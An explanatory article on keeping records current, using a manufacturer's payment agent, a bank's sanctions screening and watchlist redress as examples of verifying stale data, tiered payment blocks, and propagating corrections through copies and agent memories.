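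The manufacturer could apply the same idea to its supplier file. If bank details expire after 12 months, the agent should ask for confirmation after eight, to leave time to reach somebody. But a website can automatically prove in seconds that it controls its address, whereas a small foundry has to answer a call or an email from every customer. Expiry by default therefore suits bank details better than catalogue addresses, where an occasional mistake is less trouble than the calls.

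### What a reviewer can add

Asking a person to decide helps only if that person can find out something the agent doesn't know. An employee who opens Tarn's entry and sees the same 2019 bank details has no more reason to doubt them than the agent had. The employee's approval adds only a name and a recent date to the old evidence, as the reviews of the Belgrade target did in 1999.

People also tend to accept what a computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. An employee who usually sees the agent get payments right may approve the next one without reading it. AHRQ lists a related problem in hospitals, where staff can become too dependent on alerts. They may then assume an order is safe because no alert appeared.

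Time pressure makes this worse. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that British nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' self-reports. Payment reviewers may do worse, because nurses can at least look at the patient.

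A useful handover gives the reviewer something to investigate and the power to act on it:

| Part of the handover | For Tarn's payment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the evidence | Bank details last confirmed on 12 June 2019 | A recent review date can't hide the age of the details |
| Conflicting evidence | The invoice gives a different street address from the file | A move makes other changes more likely |
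| Failed checks | Two unanswered calls on 4 December | The reviewer can try something else |
| An independent contact | A company engineer who visited the foundry last week | A number on a forged invoice would lead to the forger |
| Authority to stop | The reviewer can hold the payment without a manager's consent | Doubt is enough to prevent a loss |
| Reason for any override | A written note of the new evidence, with no default option | Others can check the decision later |

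The handover to a person also needs a rule for when nobody replies. If the payment goes out anyway after an hour, the handover has worked only as a warning. Holding the payment until someone replies has the same effect as blocking it.

An organisation can't judge reviewers by how often they override the agent's warnings, because many overrides are right. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends also monitoring how many alerts people receive, how long they take to respond, what reasons they give and what happens afterwards. A more direct test would be to add a few records with known errors to the queue, none involving real money, and count how many the reviewers catch.

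### The case against blocking

Blocks can do serious harm to people whose records are correct. Suppose a company refuses to pay wages into any account that nobody has confirmed in the past year. If all 400 employees' accounts are unconfirmed but only four have changed, the rule leaves 396 people with correct records unpaid. Some will miss their rent. People whom Social Security wrongly records as dead face the same kind of harm when their benefits stop.

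In an emergency, even a short block can be too long. The four patients in the warfarin trial needed their drugs promptly, but the alert applied equally to them and to patients who could wait. A payment agent has the same problem if a supplier needs money today to deliver heating fuel to a hospital.

People who find a check intolerable may also switch it off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes hospital staff deliberately disabling or avoiding alarms because of fatigue. Managers may go on believing that a disabled block works.

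These objections are strong against blocks that depend on age alone. In the wages example, the company can also use last month's pay as evidence. If the money arrived and the employee didn't complain, the account was probably still right a month ago, however old the form is. The company then needs to stop only payments to new, changed or long-unused accounts, and somebody must be able to release a stopped payment quickly in an emergency.

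### A payment policy in three tiers

The policy below sorts payments by how easily the manufacturer could undo them. It applies when the bank details have passed their age limit and the agent can't confirm them. The amounts and times are examples, and a real company would set its own based on its losses and delays.

| Tier | Examples | What the agent does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company can undo it alone | Scheduling a payment that it can still cancel | Proceeds and logs the age of the details | Nothing changes until the payment is due for release, when the agent applies tier 2 or 3 |
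| 2. The company can probably recover the money or afford the loss | Payments under £1,000, and regular wages or invoices paid to the same account last month | Pays the usual amount, holds any unusual excess and adds the payment to a daily list for staff | The payment stands, and the excess moves to tier 3 |
| 3. The company probably can't recover the money | Larger payments to a new, changed or long-unused account | Blocks the payment and hands it to a named person | A second person gets the case after four hours and the finance director after one working day, but the payment never goes out by default |

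In an emergency, two people together can release a tier 3 payment if they record their reason. They should first consider sending only part of the money.

On Friday 4 December the agent schedules Tarn's £20,000 payment for Tuesday, which is a tier 1 action. Releasing the payment is a tier 3 action because the company hasn't used the account since 2019, so the agent sends the case to a reviewer straight away. On Monday the reviewer gets the manager's mobile number from the engineer who visited the foundry and confirms the account. The payment goes out on time, and the observation date of the bank details becomes 7 December 2026. If the reviewer hadn't reached anyone, the payment would have been late.

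Orrin Valve's monthly invoice is in tier 2, because last month's payment arrived. If an email asks the manufacturer to pay Orrin into a different account, that payment belongs in tier 3, even if the email is only an hour old, because a fraudster could have sent it. When an employee sends new bank details, the agent can block the change and keep paying the old account until someone confirms the new one. If the old account has closed, the bank will normally return the money.

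Staff will find that most tier 3 blocks were unnecessary. If 2% of the details are wrong, 98 of every 100 blocked payments would have reached the right account. At £100 per delay, those 98 blocks cost £9,800. If each payment is £20,000 and the company could recover none of it, the other two blocks save £40,000.

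## Carrying a correction to every copy of a record

When the reviewer confirmed Tarn's bank details, the manufacturer had only one file to update. Most corrections have to reach several copies of a record, often held by organisations that don't know about each other.

Suppose OFAC, the US sanctions office, removes Dravik Shipping, an invented freight company, from its list on Tuesday 10 November 2026. Dravik carries valves for the manufacturer, whose bank has been blocking payments to Dravik. OFAC recently took 76 outdated entries off its main list, including dead people and scrapped ships, in the first round of a clean-up (US Treasury, *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*). It removed 84 more in a second round in July 2026 (US Treasury, *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*).

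### Four copies of one sanctions entry

The bank buys its data from a vendor that combines many countries' sanctions lists. Every night the vendor's software downloads OFAC's list, adds new entries and updates changed ones. Unless the software also deletes entries missing from the new list, Dravik stays in the vendor's data indefinitely. A duplicate entry for Dravik would have the same effect, and OFAC's July clean-up found 18 sets of duplicates.

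The bank keeps its own copy of the vendor's data so that it can screen payments quickly. This copy goes out of date when an update fails and nobody notices. In 2023, for example, OFAC retired several old file formats. A bank whose software kept trying to download a retired file, and ignored the error, would have gone on screening payments against the last file it had downloaded.

On 3 November the bank's payment agent looked up Dravik and saved the note "Dravik Shipping is under sanctions, do not pay". Updating the bank's copy of Dravik's record doesn't change this note, because nothing links the two. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agent memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, by deleting, correcting or replacing a source that other stored items came from. Between 70% and 94% of the affected items were still available to the agent afterwards.

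The last copy is a weekly report that a second agent wrote from the first agent's notes: "Two freight suppliers cannot receive payments." A search for Dravik won't find this sentence because the name is gone. The sentence also lacks a source, which makes it hard to correct. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models whose summary had kept its source worked out the answer again when a user merely asked whether they were sure, while models whose summary had lost it repeated the wrong value or declined to answer. Even when the researchers gave a Claude Opus model the correct value, it adopted that value in only 22% of trials.

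Someone who spots the error should correct the report itself. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) points out that a repair to a shared record reaches every later agent that inherits it, while a warning to one agent changes only how that agent responds.

### Change feeds and version numbers

A change feed lists what a database has added, changed or deleted since an earlier version. OFAC's *Sanctions List Service* offers one as a "delta file". OpenSanctions' *Tracking data changes with dataset delta files* describes another, still in beta testing, which a bank would use like this:

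1. The bank stores the version number of the copy it has loaded.
2. It gets the list of versions that OpenSanctions has published since then.
3. It downloads the changes for each of those versions.
4. It applies them in order, oldest first. Each change adds, replaces or deletes one record.

The version numbers let the bank notice that it has missed an update. The index covers only the last 100 versions, so a bank with an older copy has to reload everything. The example in the documentation has three versions within ten hours. At that pace, 100 versions would cover about 20 days.

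A deletion in this feed contains the record's identifier but no reason. When OpenSanctions merges two records, the feed shows two deletions and one addition. A bank that clears a customer as soon as the linked identifier disappears could therefore clear a company that is still sanctioned under a new identifier. OFAC's removal of duplicates could mislead a bank in the same way. Adding a reason to each deletion, such as "delisted", "merged" or "duplicate", would fix this. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Treasury has said it could reinstate names, so the bank shouldn't put Dravik on a permanent list of cleared companies.

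### Truth maintenance

A change feed can correct the bank's copy, but the agent's note and the weekly report aren't in that copy. To find them, software needs dependency records, which list the facts behind each conclusion. The software can then follow the links from a corrected fact to every conclusion drawn from it.

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a way to do this called truth maintenance. Every statement is either "in" or "out", and a conclusion is in as long as at least one complete set of reasons for it is in. Suppose Pell Holdings owns 60% of Dravik and is on OFAC's list too. OFAC's rules also require a block on any company in which listed owners hold at least 50%, so the bank has two separate reasons to block Dravik.

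| Statement | Reasons | After OFAC removes Dravik | After OFAC also removes Pell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Dravik is on the list | OFAC's list | Out | Out |
| B. A listed company owns 60% of Dravik | OFAC's list and a share register | In | Out |
| C. The bank must block Dravik | A alone, or B alone | In | Out |
| D. The bank must hold Dravik's invoice | C | In | Out |
| E. Two freight suppliers cannot receive payments | C, and a block on another supplier | In | Out |

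When OFAC removes Dravik, the software marks A as out and checks what depended on it. C still has a reason, so the software stops there. When OFAC later removes Pell, C loses its last reason, and the software marks C, D and E as out. The second agent then has to rewrite its report, because one freight supplier is still blocked.

Reasons become circular if the payment agent cites the weekly report in support of its own note. The note and the report then support each other, and both could remain after the removal. To prevent this, a truth maintenance system accepts a statement only if its reasons lead back to something outside the circle, in this case OFAC's list.

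### Dependency records in agent memory

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested agents that check items such as software libraries before publishing them. A library might pass because a component it uses has a valid signing key. Weeks later, a user mentions, without naming the library, that someone has revoked the key. Agents that stored each fact separately published 62% of the items that had failed because of a problem further up their chain of dependencies. Agents whose memory recorded what each result depended on published 0.3%, and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

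That result depends on when the agents learn about the links. When users mentioned the links in a different conversation from the check, the agents published 9% to 22% of these items. Discarding every stored result after any failure was as safe as using the dependency records but needed 32% more checks. A small firm might find the extra checks acceptable.

Zhao and colleagues built a stricter system that withdraws everything derived from a changed source, rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence, and restores only the items that pass its checks. With complete dependency records, no affected item stayed in use. When the researchers randomly removed 1% of the links in those records, 17.7% of affected items stayed in use, presumably because one missing link can stop the system from finding any of the items beyond it. The system also loses a lot of useful material. After a deletion, it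 rebuilt 22% of the items it tried to save in one benchmark and 5% in the other.

An incomplete record of which facts support which conclusions can still be enough to find the conclusions that a correction makes wrong, if it contains the right links. In tests that Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, a language model noted which facts supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, its links led from a corrected fact to only about half of the conclusions that depended on it, but to at least 95% of the conclusions that were now wrong. The same number of random links led to about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions.

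The block on Dravik shows how this is possible. If the software records only the listing as the reason for the block, it can ignore any news about Pell while Dravik is listed, because the listing alone justifies the block. Once OFAC removes Dravik from the list, the software has to re-evaluate the block using all the facts, including Pell's share.

In a small memory, dependency records may add little. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, switched off the step that follows dependencies, errors rose from 3 to 11 in 300 questions, an increase that could be due to chance. Each case had only six older memories, so the new evidence usually reached the model even without that step. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, which would be impossible for a memory bank with millions of notes.

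### Finding the error and getting the new answer right

An agent that finds an outdated conclusion may replace it with another wrong one. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied values that a model had worked out from a person's records, such as a list of "important contacts" defined by a minimum number of recent meetings, and then changed the definitions. A memory system that never detected the changes got 7.5% of the affected values right. One that detected nearly every change and had its model recalculate the values got 6.7%.

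The study's four open-weight models, all fairly small, got at most 25% of such values right on a second attempt, while exact calculation got at least 91%. Having the model write a short program for each definition closed most of the gap. The bank should likewise put its ownership rule in a program, so that no model has to add up shareholdings from memory.

Models also drop conclusions that are still justified. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. They then withdrew the priority. The models answered correctly 93.1% of the time when this changed the right answer, but only 46.7% of the time when the same candidate also had the highest score and so was still the right choice. Brief written reasoning raised the lower figure to 74.5%.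 For Dravik, the equivalent mistake would be to release the payment on 10 November even though Pell is still on the list. The newest commercial models weren't in the test and may do better.

### Deleting a fact that has left traces

Suppose one of Dravik's directors asks the bank to delete his home address. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that deletion should cover the matching messages and everything derived from them. That can be a lot of text. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleted text can also remain in unused parts of the database file, in search indexes and in backups. One version of Mem0 copies the text of each deleted memory into its history table.

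Sometimes the remaining messages are enough to work out the deleted fact. In an example from *MemCut* (2026), a user asks an assistant to forget that the user's company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. The relevant messages ranked between 3rd and 141st in similarity to the request. A clean-up that considered the 20 most similar messages deleted two of the relevant ones, and the fact still followed from the others.

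*Always-On Agents* notes that a summary is even harder to correct when it no longer has links to its sources. Software can only guess what those links were. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system in which a model proposes older statements that new evidence might affect, and a second step checks each one against the original messages. The system isn't guaranteed to find every affected statement.

When the bank corrects a status, it should keep the old one and mark it as ended, as with Orrin's former director. In the PACMI tests, a system that rewrote memories in place correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past.

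### Splitting two companies after a false match

Suppose the manufacturer's software merged the records of Orrin Valve and Orrin Valve Services, the unrelated firm in liquidation, and an employee notices the mistake in December. By then the combined record contains several kinds of facts.

| Fact in the combined record | Origin | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Registered office in Bradford | Register entry for Orrin Valve | Goes to Orrin Valve |
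| In liquidation | Register entry for Orrin Valve Services | Goes to Orrin Valve Services |
| Credit limit of zero | Calculation from both sets of facts | The software recalculates it for each company |
| Phone number for accounts | An employee, after the merge | Somebody has to ring it |

The split is easy for the first two facts if the software kept the original records. If it kept only the combined one, an employee has to look up each fact again. The software should also undo any merges that followed automatically from the first, and withdraw conclusions such as the frozen payment. It has to store the decision that the companies are different, or the next matching run will calculate the same score and merge them again.

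Other organisations may still use the combined identifier. A feed like OpenSanctions' would presumably show the split as one deletion and two additions, so each user would have to work out which of the two companies it deals with. The same mixing happens on watchlists. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, published in August 2025, mentions innocent travellers whose identifying details ended up in the record of a suspected terrorist.

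### Duties under European and US law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US Fair Credit Reporting Act both require organisations to correct records, but only records about people. As a company, Dravik has no rights under either law, though its directors may. The GDPR applies to most organisations that handle personal data. The American law mainly covers consumer reporting agencies, which sell reports on people for decisions about credit, jobs or insurance.

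| Duty | GDPR | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Article 5: keep data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and take every reasonable step to fix errors without delay | Follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" |
| Public records | No separate rule | If a record could cost someone a job, either tell the person about the report or keep strict procedures to ensure that the record is complete and up to date |
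| Disputes | Article 16: correct inaccurate data without undue delay, normally replying within a month | Investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything inaccurate or unverifiable |
| Earlier recipients | Article 19: tell every recipient about the correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Tell recipients if the person asks and names them, going back two years for employers and six months for others |

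The last row matters most for copies. Under the GDPR, the organisation has to find the recipients and tell the person who they are if asked. Under the American law, the person has to ask, and may not know who bought the report. Neither rule guarantees that a correction will reach anyone who got the data from those recipients.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a November 2021 opinion that matching people by name alone does not meet the accuracy standard in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The opinion was one of 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. One reason CFPB (2025) gave was that the bureau had committed to issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. The withdrawal does not change the Act or earlier court rulings, so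 a company that matches by name alone can still lose in court, as TransUnion did against Sergio Ramirez.

### Redress for travellers

Travellers who have trouble at US airports or borders can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, DHS TRIP. US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent it about 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023, according to GAO. Only 289 of these complaints concerned the terrorist watchlist:

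| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 |
| Removal from the watchlist | 88 |
| The person was never on the list but resembled someone who was | 21 |
| Move to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 |

Of the 268 complaints from people who were actually on the list, 88, or about a third, led to removal. The share of all entries that should be removed is probably lower, since people with a good case have more reason to complain. Still, the agencies' routine reviews had left those 88 entries in place.

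The 21 misidentified people had no entries of their own to remove, because they had been matched to somebody else's. Agencies handle such cases with exceptions. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, puts the traveller on a Cleared List, and the border agency creates its own override record. The traveller may also get a seven-digit number to enter when booking a flight. According to GAO, the Cleared List prevents delays for people who use the number correctly, so the traveller has to supply the correction with every booking.

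People on the No Fly List can ask for a further review, in which the government may confirm their status and give reasons. Nine people asked for one in this period. By the end of the period, one had been moved to a less restrictive list and eight were still waiting.

In March 2025 GAO made 24 recommendations about the watchlist, and 23 were still open that August. Several call for deadlines, including one for the redress process overall and one for removing or changing records in the database behind the international part of the list. PCLOB (2025), the federal privacy oversight board, also recommended reasonable deadlines, annual public reports and clear notice that applicants can hire a lawyer. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* criticises DHS for generally not telling travellers why they face extra screening, even after they complain.

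### Where the law stops

The government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the watchlist. According to GAO, the official reason is that suspects who knew they were listed could change their behaviour or destroy evidence. That reason is much stronger for a current investigation than for an entry that should have ended years ago, but the person can't tell which applies to them. The Senate committee also found it unclear how far agencies share the watchlist outside the federal government, and agencies can't send a correction to recipients that nobody has listed.

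Other copies fall outside these laws. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed to treat data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, as consumer reporting agencies, but it later dropped the plan, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *CFPB Withdraws Proposed FCRA Data Broker Rule*. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, and this exemption could cover notes in someone's private assistant. Neither law gives a right to correct records about buildings, so neither would have required anyone to copy the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school into the targeting database.

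Correcting facts inside a trained model is a different problem, because no field holds the old value. Zhao and colleagues studied this with an extra set of model weights trained on examples of tool use. Repairing only the stored memories removed every outdated item from use, but the model scored 12.5% on suppressing what it was supposed to forget, compared with 8.7% without any repair. Retraining only the weights raised that score to 85.7% but left most of the outdated memories in use. Combining the two repairs fixed both problems. A bank that rents its model can't retrain it this way, so it has to supply the current status with each request and check the output.

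### Timing a correction

An organisation can measure all this by planting a false record, correcting it and timing how long anyone goes on using the old value. A bank can't add an invented company to OFAC's list, but it can add one to its own internal list of blocked companies:

1. Staff enter the company as blocked and let the usual systems copy it for a month. They give the agents ordinary tasks involving the company, so that notes and summaries form.
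2. They remove the block and record the time.
3. They test each system after an hour and a day, then after one, two, four and eight weeks, which are the intervals that Xu and colleagues used. Each test is a task, such as preparing a payment in a test account, because agents that answer a direct question correctly may still act on the old fact.
4. For each system, they record the last time it used the old value.

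Testing can refresh a copy if the agent looks the company up again and saves the result, so the bank should use a different invented company for each interval. It should report the slowest system's time as well as the average, which would be only about four days if 19 systems switched within a day and one was still blocking payments after eight weeks.

Scoring needs a strict rule, such as the one in *HEAMS* (2026), where an answer passes after a change only if it gives the new value alone. "Blocked, though possibly cleared" would fail. For deleted information, an answer fails if it mentions the old value at all. That suits a deleted home address, but the bank should still get a correct answer when it asks whether the company was blocked last month.

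Some of the invented companies should have a second reason for the block, such as a blocked owner. Otherwise an agent that drops every block at the first correction would get a perfect score.

The bank can also work out which part of a system needs improvement, using a formula from Xu and colleagues. If m is the share of changes that the system misses, r the share of its repairs that are right, and a the share of missed cases that it happens to get right anyway, its accuracy is

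(1 − m)r + ma.

If a system misses 20% of changes, gets none of those right, and correctly repairs half of the rest, it scores 40%. Catching every change would raise the score to 50%, while correctly repairing every change it already catches would raise it to 80%.

These tests cover only the copies the bank knows about. To find others, staff can give each invented company an address on a street that doesn't exist, then search for the street name in shared folders, agents' notes and the data vendors send back.
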